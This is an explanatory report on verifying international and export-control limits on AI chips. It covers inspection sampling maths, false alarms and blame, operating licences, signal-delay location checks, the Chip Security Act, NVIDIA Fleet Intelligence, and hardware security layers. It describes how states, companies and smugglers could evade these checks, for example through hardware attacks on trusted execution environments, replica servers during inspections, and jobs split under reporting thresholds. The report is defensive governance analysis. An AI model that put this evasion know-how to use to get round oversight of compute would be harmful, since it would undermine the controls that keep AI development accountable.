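The discovery also has to come in time. In Gan's model, a lagging state that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If it starts a year later, it needs only 8.6 months, because its stock of chips has kept growing. Discovering the cheating after ten months would therefore be soon enough in the first case but too late in the second.

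### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. Suppose State A has altered 1% of a large fleet, and inspectors pick 300 chips at random. If they recognise every altered chip they examine, they find at least one with probability 95.1%. If they recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, the probability falls to 77.8%. With f as the fraction altered, r as the chance of recognising an altered chip and n as the number inspected, the formula is:

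chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − fr)<sup>n</sup>

For the same fraction of altered chips, 300 inspections work about as well on a fleet of a million chips as on a fleet of 20,000.

The formula assumes that the inspections are independent. Picking chips without repeats breaks this assumption slightly, in the inspectors' favour, but shared errors matter far more. If State A altered the chips in the same way, a recognition rate of 50% could mean that the test has an even chance of working on all the altered chips or on none of them. The 300 inspections would then succeed only 47.5% of the time, and more inspections could not raise that above 50%.

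Large violations are easier to deter than small ones. In an example from *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced model training, an auditor examines 10 of 200 items. If one item is false, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain from cheating, but if ten are false, 1.45 times is enough. The calculation assumes a cheater who is risk-neutral, cheats once and cannot escape the penalty if caught.

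*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proposes sampled checks on the answers AI models produce. It lists several arrangements that would void the deterrent, including a random draw that the prover can influence, deadlines that nobody enforces, and a rule that lets the prover submit several records for the same job.

Hidden retries weaken deterrence the most. If a prover can audit itself in secret and submit only a version that passes, five independent tries cut a 10% chance of detection to 0.001%. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that the penalty would then have to be at least 99,999 times the gain. If the prover instead committed five violations and each faced a real audit, the chance of at least one detection would rise to 41%.

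Inspectors can also sample only the chips on their list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Smaller known companies hold some of the other 4.5 million, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A 95.1% detection rate in the declared fleet does not apply to chips outside it.

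### False alarms and the question of blame

Real inspections also produce false alarms. If inspectors wrongly flag one honest chip in 1,000, an honest state has a 25.9% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 inspections. With four such rounds a year, the annual chance is about 70%.

When most states comply, most of the states that set off alarms may be honest. Suppose one state in ten has altered 1% of its chips, and inspectors recognise every altered chip they check. A cheating state sets off at least one alarm 96% of the time and an honest state 26% of the time. But there are nine honest states for every cheating one, so about 71% of the states with an alarm are honest. If the verifier waited for two alarms before accusing a state, it would accuse only 3.7% of honest states, but it would expose a cheating state 84% of the time instead of 96%.

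Cankaya calls the difficulty of finding an anomaly's cause the attribution problem. When a record fails to match, the cause may be deliberate evasion, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or checking software that wrongly flagged an unusual case. A state that can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear from detection. But if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

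Aumann and Lindell avoid this problem by requiring that their protocols accuse only parties that really cheated. Hardware inspectors have no such guarantee, so p in the deterrence condition has to be the chance that cheating leads to a penalty, which is lower than the chance that it sets off an alarm. *Seal, Then Sample* multiplies the chance of an audit by the chance that an audit detects cheating. For hardware, the product should also include the chance that investigators can show the tampering was deliberate. If inspectors detect tampering 95.1% of the time but can prove intent in only 30% of those cases, p falls to 28.5%, and the loss needed to deter cheating rises from about a twentieth of the gain to two and a half times the gain.

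Cankaya proposes that the parties test the system before deployment to learn which false alarms it produces and why. They would also agree in advance on a staged investigation, in which the prover discloses more at each stage until the parties can attribute the anomaly to error or malice. Cankaya does not specify the stages, but Baker and colleagues suggest a sequence that would fit. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then conduct a focused investigation, then demand more intrusive checks in a limited area. If doubts remained, it could demand a temporary shutdown of the cluster or impose partial penalties. The early steps are undemanding enough to use on every alarm, so an honest state with a faulty chip would not suffer much.

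But an investigation takes time, and a guilty state can drag it out. In Gan's example, the two states can sustain their pause for 18.9 months if each can respond to a violation as soon as it finds one. If the response takes two months, they can sustain it for only 10.9 months. Time spent establishing blame would have the same effect, so the stages need deadlines.

### Is evidence of tampering enough?

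If exposure deters cheating, hardware that reveals tampering may be able to replace hardware that withstands it. Ansari argues this about states, whose laboratories could probably defeat any single chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also rejects absolute security as the goal and aims only to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. Tamper-evident hardware is probably quicker and simpler to build than hardware that disables itself, and a false alarm leads to an inspector's visit instead of the loss of an expensive chip. Designers also don't have to prove that no laboratory could ever break the device. Cankaya doubts that anyone will be able to prove this soon, if ever, against an adversary whose full abilities are unknown.

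*Technical Options* offers a poor precedent for this standard, the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no inspection system, though the paper credits impromptu inspections under it with making secret violations more costly. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for years after joining.

Tamper evidence still works only if there are inspections and a penalty the adversary cares about. Baker and colleagues therefore call for random inspections wherever a chip's secure boot is tamper-evident but not tamper-proof.

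Deterrence also weakens when cheating takes only a few chips. *Technical Options* notes that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but considers it difficult to do this to a large share of a data centre's chips without detection. That difficulty offers little protection if a cheater needs only one chip, for instance to steal a model. If one chip in State A's cluster of 20,000 had been altered, 300 random inspections would find it 1.5% of the time. To deter cheating, the loss from being caught would then have to be 66 times the gain from going undetected. To find the chip 90% of the time, inspectors would have to examine 18,000 chips.

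The secret rehearsals that Cankaya warns about are harder to counter because they remove the covert attacker's main disadvantage. The state would choose the alteration that inspectors are least likely to recognise, and the verifier might not know how low that chance was. If practice reduced the chance of recognising an altered chip from 50% to 10%, 300 inspections would have only a 25.9% chance of exposing a state that had altered 1% of its chips. At the error rate used above, the same number of inspections would be just as likely to raise a false alarm about an honest state.

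Cankaya replies that even a rehearsed attack has to get past every layer of protection at once, on every attempt. The proposal therefore treats seals as one layer among several and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the hardware for as long as it is in use. Practising how to get past a foreign guard is much harder for a state than practising how to open an enclosure in its own laboratory.

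## Which mechanisms hold against smugglers and companies?

Smugglers and companies are easier to restrain than states. A smuggler has little money to spend on defeating a chip's security. A large AI company has plenty, but if caught it could lose customers and access to chips, and its executives might go to prison. Mechanisms that a state laboratory could defeat may still work against both smugglers and companies, and some of these mechanisms are already in use.

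### What a company would try first

Ansari expects companies to exploit software and rules, for example by arranging work so that a monitoring program misreads it. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, James Petrie and Onni Aarne also expect physical tampering with a few chips. Exploiting a software flaw is cheaper than physical tampering. It needs no laboratory, leaves no marks on the hardware and may work on every chip of the same model. Signed firmware and secure boot make software attacks harder, but according to a RAND report that Ansari cites, they do not protect the processor itself from physical attack.

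A regulator has more reason to fear physical tampering by companies when it limits how many chips may work together than when it requires a licence for each chip. If every chip needs its own licence, altering ten chips frees only ten chips. With cluster limits, O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could link clusters that are supposed to be separate. The company could then use all the chips in those clusters for one large training run.

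Each extra participant makes a leak more likely. Suppose each has a 2% chance of reporting the plot in any year. Five people would have a 74% chance of keeping the secret for three years, but 50 people would have only a 5% chance. The Volkswagen fraud involved dozens of employees, but they only had to cheat on a standard emissions test. A regulator that always checks chips in the same announced way would give an AI company a similar opportunity, whereas random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers would make cheating harder.

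A company that rents its chips from another business cannot physically tamper with them. It also leaves records with that business, which has its own reasons to keep them accurate.

### Cloud records, customer checks and workload classifiers

Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses, of what type and for how long, because they need the figures for billing. They also track power draw and network traffic to run their services and detect fraud. Ansari rates these records as deployable now. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain how an auditor could turn them into an estimate of a customer's computation:

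operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a job achieves. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 10,000 of them running for 30 days would perform 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 40% utilisation, just over the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and 0.91 × 10<sup>25</sup> at 35%, just under it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using a default value when providers cannot measure utilisation, but near a threshold the choice of default could determine whether a customer has to report.

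The larger weakness is that each provider sees only its own customers. Ansari cites a RAND model in which the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, could be divided into 58 jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations each. None of these jobs would cross a reporting threshold set above 10<sup>22</sup>. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share warning signs with one another, as banks do to detect fraud. Sharing would not help with chips that a company runs in its own building, because the company keeps those records itself.

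Customer checks, often called "know your customer" or KYC, try to establish who is buying or renting the chips. An exporter checks the buyer against official lists of restricted organisations. These checks are easy to evade, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). Someone can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars in hours or days, while investigators may need years to uncover it and add it to a list. In one reported case involving 2,400 chips, a smuggler used a shell company in Malaysia and installed the chips in a local data centre long enough to satisfy inspectors, then shipped them to China.

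Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters investigate high-risk buyers more thoroughly, including their owners, directors, intended use and data-centre addresses. Commercial software can search corporate filings for hidden links, though its results are limited by the quality of the filings it covers. Outside auditors would check that exporters had carried out these investigations. US guidance already forbids exporters from deliberately avoiding information that might reveal a problem. But customer checks happen before the sale, so they cannot show where a chip goes afterwards. Chip designers and server makers are also not generally liable for what a reseller's customers do unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert the chips.

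A workload classifier is a program that infers what kind of job a cluster is running from signals such as power use, network traffic and memory activity, without needing to see the customer's code or data. Ansari reports that such classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The figure comes from *Governing Through the Cloud*, a policy paper by Heim and colleagues, and concerns classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which holds records from a research computing centre. It does not measure accuracy against a customer who is trying to deceive the classifier. Ansari says that nobody has systematically tested this, and that accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across several providers.

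Even without evasion, 95% accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose 2% of the jobs on a general-purpose cloud are AI training, and the classifier mislabels 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs. Only 28% of the jobs it flagged would be training. A provider could still use the result to decide which billing records to examine, but not to accuse a customer.

Together, records, customer checks and classifiers should catch a careless company and make evasion harder for a careful one. They do little against a smuggler whose chips have already left the country.

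### How an operating licence works

An operating licence addresses this problem directly by making a diverted chip less useful. O'Gara and colleagues, who adapt a design from Petrie, describe the licence as permission for a chip to do a set amount of work. The chip doesn't need to stay online, but its owner must obtain a new licence before the old one runs out.

1. The licence provider signs each licence with a private key. The chip checks the signature using the matching public key, which the manufacturer has stored where nobody can change it. This stops owners from forging licences.
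2. The licence names one device, and the chip compares the name with its own permanent identity. Otherwise an owner could obtain one licence and use it on a thousand chips.
3. Each licence has a number that rises by one every time the provider issues a new one. The chip remembers the last number it used and rejects older licences, so the owner cannot load them again.
4. A meter on the chip counts the work done, which stops the owner from using more than the licence allows. It could count operations, energy or data transfers. Petrie favours clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, because they are easy to count and closely related to the amount of AI training a chip can do. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, 30 days of continuous work comes to about 3.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles.
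5. When the count reaches the limit, the licence expires. A smuggler therefore cannot keep using the licence that came with the chip.
6. Without a valid licence, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced performance, so the owner cannot simply ignore the expiry. Ansari mentions a RAND design that cuts performance to 1%, at which 1,000 smuggled chips would do the work of ten.

Intel already sells a commercial version of the idea, Intel On Demand, in which customers pay for licences that unlock extra functions on a chip. A buyer may be willing to spend much more to defeat an export-control licence than an Intel customer would to avoid a fee, because the buyer would gain a chip that it could not lawfully buy.

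Every step of licensing depends on parts of the chip that the owner must not be able to alter. The public key and device identity have to be permanent, and the chip has to retain the last licence number even if someone cuts the power. The meter has to count correctly, and the owner must not be able to bypass the performance limit. The licence provider must also keep its private key secret, since anyone who stole it could license any chip. Manufacturers rarely make commercial chips this secure, so a licence may stop a small trading firm but fail against a foreign buyer with a good laboratory. To resist such buyers, designers have proposed building off-switches throughout the chip.

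Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might add simple licensing to existing chips. This would be much faster than waiting for a new chip design, but the system would rely on the security the chips already have. CNAS sees another benefit in renewing licences regularly, because the provider can require an owner to install security updates before issuing the next licence.

A shorter licence gives thieves less use of stolen chips, but honest owners have to renew it more often. If someone stole 400 chips just after their owner had renewed the licences for 30 days, the thief would get up to 12,000 chip-days of full performance. A one-day licence would reduce that to 400, but any failure at the licence provider would soon slow honest owners' data centres. Even with 30-day licences, a fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 1.2 million licences a year, and O'Gara and colleagues list checking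 licences at this scale as an open problem.

A licence limits how much work a chip does, but does not show what the work is or where the chip is. The provider needs other evidence to decide whether to renew the licence, and the most relevant evidence of smuggling is the chip's location.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate a chip in a data centre, since the owner may be able to fake the signal. The leading alternative is to measure how quickly the chip answers a message. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable challenge. The chip signs its answer with a private key that no other chip has, and the landmark measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the answer.

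Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 km there and back, so the device that answered is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. Several landmarks can narrow the area further, since the device has to be within range of all of them.

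Timing a chip's answers is more useful for ruling places out than for finding the chip. A 10-millisecond answer to a landmark in Singapore shows that the chip is not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A 30-millisecond answer shows only that it is within 3,000 km, an area that includes parts of China and most of South-East Asia. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the measurements fail to rule that out. Smugglers would then gain nothing by slowing their answers, but honest owners with poor connections would also come under suspicion.

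Chips near a border need closer landmarks. To show that a chip is less than 150 km away, a landmark must receive the chip's answer within 1.5 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could use up much of that time. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmarks around countries where diversion is likely. O'Gara and colleagues suggest satellite links for cases that need unusual accuracy, although the chip's owner would probably have to install an antenna.

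How easily an owner could fake a location depends partly on how the verifier calculates distance. Many methods estimate it from typical delays on the local internet, so an owner with an unusually direct private connection could appear closer to a landmark than it is. A calculation based on the physical speed limit is less precise but much harder to defeat. A strict verifier would use the speed of radio signals, about 300 km per millisecond, which increases the radius for a 10-millisecond answer from 1,000 km to 1,500 km. In the Singapore example, that radius still rules out mainland China.

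If an owner extracted a chip's private key, another device could answer for it from a permitted country, and the limit on signal speed would not reveal the substitution. Someone who took control of the landmarks could falsify the measurements. Ansari considers large-scale faking mostly a theoretical concern, while Avellar and Grunewald state that adversaries can evade the method. The two positions are compatible if the adversary is a small smuggler, who is unlikely to have a private network or a laboratory that can extract keys, but a state-linked buyer might have both.

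The method also cannot locate a chip that is switched off. A shipment could disappear between the factory and the data centre without producing a suspicious measurement, and the first sign would be that the chips never responded. A chip's location does not identify its user either, so the method would not detect a restricted company renting chips in a permitted country over the internet.

Location checks are cheap, although cost estimates vary. Ansari puts the total at less than $1 million over several years, while Avellar and Grunewald give less than $1 million for the firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Both estimates rely on a study by Brass and Aarne. Even the higher figure is small compared with the profits of a large chip maker. Developers have already built a rudimentary prototype for the H100.

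### Ten ways to check exported chips

Location checks are one of ten mechanisms that Avellar and Grunewald assess in their September 2026 paper. They chose mechanisms that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, could introduce within about a year. They consider three kinds of evader: well-resourced organisations linked to a state, commercial buyers who hide behind shell companies or intermediaries, and firms set up mainly to broker sales to forbidden destinations.

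| Mechanism | Readiness | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Video inspections with fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
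| Random requests to return a chip | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location checks by signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing power supplied by clouds | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

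The ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not test results. "High" is supposed to mean that all three kinds of evader would struggle to defeat the mechanism, but some of the high ratings seem generous. Avellar and Grunewald themselves describe ways around location checks, and a recent criminal case casts doubt on inspections.

In that case, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the 2026 indictment, non-working replicas replaced servers that had already left, and one defendant posed as a law firm assistant during the inspection. If the allegations are true, the deception did not require a chip laboratory, and the smugglers had help from inside an established company, so a verifier cannot assume that smugglers are outsiders who know little about the product. Avellar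 and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of company representatives and make sure the equipment works. A stronger test would be to switch on a sample of chips and have each one prove its identity with its secret key.

Under the proposed random return request, BIS would choose a chip by its serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or trade office. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. A few extra removals should not disrupt data centres much, because they already remove faulty chips regularly. In a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

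Return requests work particularly well against smuggling because smugglers tend to divert a large share of a shipment. If half of a buyer's chips were missing, five random requests would have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. In the earlier example of a cheating state that had altered 1% of its chips, a similar chance of detection took about 300 inspections. But BIS would first need a registry of who owns which chip, and staff who could recognise a replica or a false serial number. BIS would also discover the smuggling only after the chips had left, so the requests would deter the registered buyer only if the law could still reach that buyer.

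Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the mechanisms. Location checks could run continuously, video inspections could periodically confirm the results, and inspectors could visit sites for high-risk exports or unexplained results. This would save inspectors' time, which matters because BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology. Private auditors could do some of the work, but there is no system for accrediting them yet.

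### US chip-tracking rules in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, the United States still had no law requiring exported AI chips to report their location, but Congress was close to passing one. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provided the money.

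By November, the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Senate version also contained the AI Overwatch Act, on sales of advanced chips, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment. On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to keep all three in the final bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act was likely, but not certain, to become law.

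The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require exported advanced chips to have a mechanism that can prevent their diversion. The committee's version called for location verification using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate", which would allow signal delay but not require it. Eastland describes the final requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. An inventory that the owner maintains is easier to falsify than a signed answer to a landmark, so the strength of the law will depend on the standard that the Commerce Department sets.

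NVIDIA launched Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service, before the law required it, and made it generally available in May 2026. A program that customers install on their servers collects data about their chips and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the program works with three generations of chips, Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only on the newer two. The service was originally optional and could not disable a chip. Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling, because operators could decline to use it.

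NVIDIA has since removed that choice for some customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced an expansion of its export-control programme that made Fleet Intelligence mandatory for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States, according to a press release quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. These companies will use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where they are. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

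NVIDIA's announcement left out much of what a verifier would need. It gave no start date and did not explain how an audit would establish a chip's location, as TecnoAndroid points out. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, equivalent to about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, including those from other manufacturers.

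The rule could deter a neocloud that wants to keep buying from NVIDIA, because the company could lose its supply. But a smuggler's shell company may need only one shipment, and whoever ends up with the chips can leave the program uninstalled. NVIDIA would then have to notice which chips had never reported, which would require a reliable list of where every chip should be.

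## Which mechanisms can catch a state that cheats in secret?

Suppose State A wants to keep its treaty but also train a model the treaty forbids. It owns the chips, guards the buildings and employs expert laboratories, so it can try many things that a smuggler or a company could not. But it has to keep every step secret, because it could lose the treaty if others found convincing evidence of even one.

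Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification to catch a state that cheats in secret. Together, the layers must show whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the known chips were used for anything else, and whether the state has hidden chips.

| Layer | What it observes | Questions it helps most with | What would defeat it |
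|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | The code, models and data that a chip handles | Declared work, its compliance and other use of known chips | A flaw in the chip, physical tampering or a compromised supplier |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Declared work and other use of known chips | Traffic that the taps miss or that nobody can decrypt |
| Analog sensors | Power draw, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Other use of known chips | Hidden work that fits within the measurement error |
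| Whistleblowers | What staff know and choose to report | All four | A small, loyal and closely watched group |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff say | All four | Staff who lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | All four | Good counter-intelligence |

Taps and sensors can't show on their own whether the declared models are safe or whether any chips have gone to a secret site. Separate trusted chips would therefore run safety tests on the models, and inspectors would follow a sample of chips from the factory to their destruction.

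### Chip security features

The chip gives a verifier the clearest view, because at every other layer the verifier has to infer from outside what the chip is doing. In Baker and colleagues' design, secure boot loads software that makes each chip sign "workload certificates", which record the code and data that produced a model or an answer. The chip also keeps a protected count of its certificates, so State A could not delete one without being noticed. Developers have released a limited open-source version. A complete version would need software that can identify which parts of memory hold a model even when State A has disguised them, and this remains an open problem.

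In April 2026, Ansari rated commercial trusted execution environments as needing further research for this purpose, mainly because those on AI chips could not yet protect a job that ran on several chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation that encrypts the links between chips and lets a remote party check the processor and the AI chips together. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the customer still cannot verify the software and routing tables that control those links. The protected groups also contain at most eight chips, while the training runs relevant to a treaty use thousands.

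Physical security is a larger problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the latest Intel and AMD products. CyberInsider reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the attack also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips, which relies on the Intel or AMD processor beside them. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) reports an attack that needs $159 in parts, control of the server's software and one brief visit to the machine.

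Two other attacks need no physical access. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one in April 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*), and XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another from September.

| Attack | Who could mount it | Cost | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Someone with physical access to the server | Under $1,000 in equipment | Stolen keys and untrustworthy reports from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA products |
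| DDRop | Someone who controls the server's software and can visit it once | $159 in parts | Access to protected memory and forged reports on Intel's product, with more limited effects on AMD's |
| Fabricked | A dishonest data-centre operator | Software only | Access to protected memory and forged reports on AMD's product |
| Mior | A dishonest data-centre operator | Software only | Access to protected memory and forged reports on AMD's product |

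The manufacturers responded differently to software and physical attacks. AMD acknowledged Fabricked and issued firmware updates, since its threat model already assumes that the operator may be dishonest. But AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because it considers physical attacks out of scope (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel (2025) also considers them out of scope. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, both companies took the same position on DDRop, which no simple software patch can fix.

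The manufacturers' decision not to defend against physical attacks may be reasonable for cloud computing. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because an attacker has to reach the machine. Under a treaty, however, the guards work for State A, so State A could mount the attacks itself.

The $159 in parts for DDRop falls within the $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest level of attacker, but that figure excludes the research and labour of the nine specialists who developed the attack. They have since published the design, so the next attacker would need less skill. A cluster of 20,000 AI chips, with eight chips per server, would need 2,500 devices, one for each server, costing about $400,000 in parts. A state could easily afford that, but hiding the installation from cameras, inspectors and staff would be harder.

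Replacing insecure chips would be slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the new chips might have flaws of their own. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Specialists told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Some companies have improved, though. Hobbyists routinely broke the iPhone's secure boot in the early 2010s, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

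### Network taps and the flexHEG

A separate device avoids some of these problems, because its designers can put security before speed and both states can examine it. One such device is a network tap, which records traffic so that the verifier can check whether it fits the declared jobs. Taps between servers are easier to build than taps between chips. They would handle about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the verifier would have to store a random sample or analyse the data immediately. Taps between chips would reveal more, but those links carry around ten times as much data and use proprietary designs that the manufacturer would have to modify.

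Nobody yet has a complete method for using recorded traffic to show that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared. If the traffic is encrypted, the state would also have to share its keys with equipment that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a schematic design for a simpler arrangement, in which a gateway at the edge of the cluster would fingerprint and timestamp everything that enters or leaves. The state would later have to show that its declared jobs account for the recorded traffic.

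A flexHEG checks the activity of each chip, or small group of chips, locally. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne) divides it into two parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure.

The guarantee processor collects information about the AI chip, such as its memory contents, instructions, network traffic and power use. It checks this information against an agreed rule, for instance a limit on the number of operations in a training run. If the chip has complied, the processor signs a certificate of compliance, which State A can show to the verifier without revealing its model. Training runs use many chips, so the guarantee processors also have to exchange authenticated records and add up their counts.

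The guarantee processor does so little that it can be small and its designers can publish the whole design for both states to inspect. It could also check some of the AI chip's arithmetic. A Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so repeating the work of one would take roughly 0.5% of the chip's computing power.

The quality of the evidence depends on where the guarantee processor is placed. If it only reads what other components report, State A might feed it false information. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions can reach the AI chip. With an interlock, no one has to trust the chip's internal workings, but the interlock has to keep up with the traffic. They estimate that encrypting an H100's ordinary external connection would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of the chip's own, compared with 3% for the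 fast links between chips and 11% for the connection to its memory. They suggest starting with the network card, which other companies can replace without redesigning the AI chip.

The secure enclosure could surround one chip, a server or a whole rack. One design derives the device's secret key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall. Opening the enclosure changes those properties and destroys the key, so the device can no longer sign certificates. Simpler versions would use seals and continuous video, as nuclear inspectors do.

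### Why might a tamper-evident enclosure be enough?

Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification because a verifier wants to know what the chips have already done, and so can wait for an inspection to reveal signs of tampering. Like other tamper evidence, the enclosure deters a secret training run on thousands of chips better than it deters the theft of one model.

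Routine repairs could weaken this protection. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, more than eight times a day, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. If technicians had to open enclosures for even a fraction of these faults, State A would have a regular excuse for broken seals. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare chips inside each enclosure, so that it can stay closed after a few failures. Requiring inspectors to attend every opening would also help, but if openings were that frequent, inspectors would have to be on site almost constantly.

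The best existing enclosures protect small cryptographic processors. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, four devices held the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard, and nobody had publicly broken them. Even so, Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available, but cannot estimate the cost per device. A state could afford to open thousands of enclosures at $1,000 each, but at $1 million each it would have to choose its targets.

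Time is another constraint. Petrie and Aarne hoped to see flexHEGs in large data centres by 2027. For hardware built into the AI chip itself, they estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work for the new chips to displace the old ones in advanced AI development. Devices added to existing chips could be deployed sooner, but they are easier to separate from the chip and need an enclosure that holds the two together.

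### Re-running a sample of the declared work

In the remaining technical layer, the verifier treats the chips as suspect and checks their results elsewhere. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result approximately matches the later checkpoint. For a model that answers customers' questions, the verifier checks a random sample of the answers by generating them again.

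*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system of this kind for customers who cannot see a company's model. AFTUNE divides the model into blocks of layers and records the data at the boundaries between them. During training, the company gives the customer fingerprints of these records, and the customer later chooses which blocks and steps to check. A trusted execution environment confirms that the records match the fingerprints, then repeats only the chosen calculations.

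Against a state, the work must be repeated somewhere better protected than current trusted execution environments. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and operates the chips, which prevents State A from altering the tests. State A controls what leaves the building, so the verifier cannot take the model.

Even honest work may not repeat exactly, because computers round numbers and adding them in a different order can change the result slightly. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to repeating a model's answers exactly and give a fix for each, including whole-number arithmetic and recorded random seeds. Training is harder to repeat exactly, but in some experiments the natural variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

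A more serious problem is that a record could pass the check even though State A never did the work as described. The verifier can make this difficult by requiring a random order for the training data and by testing each checkpoint for memorisation of the most recent training data. These defences have had only limited testing. Random ordering also does not work for forms of reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training. For those, the verifier would have to check how the model produced the data, and methods for doing so are less developed.

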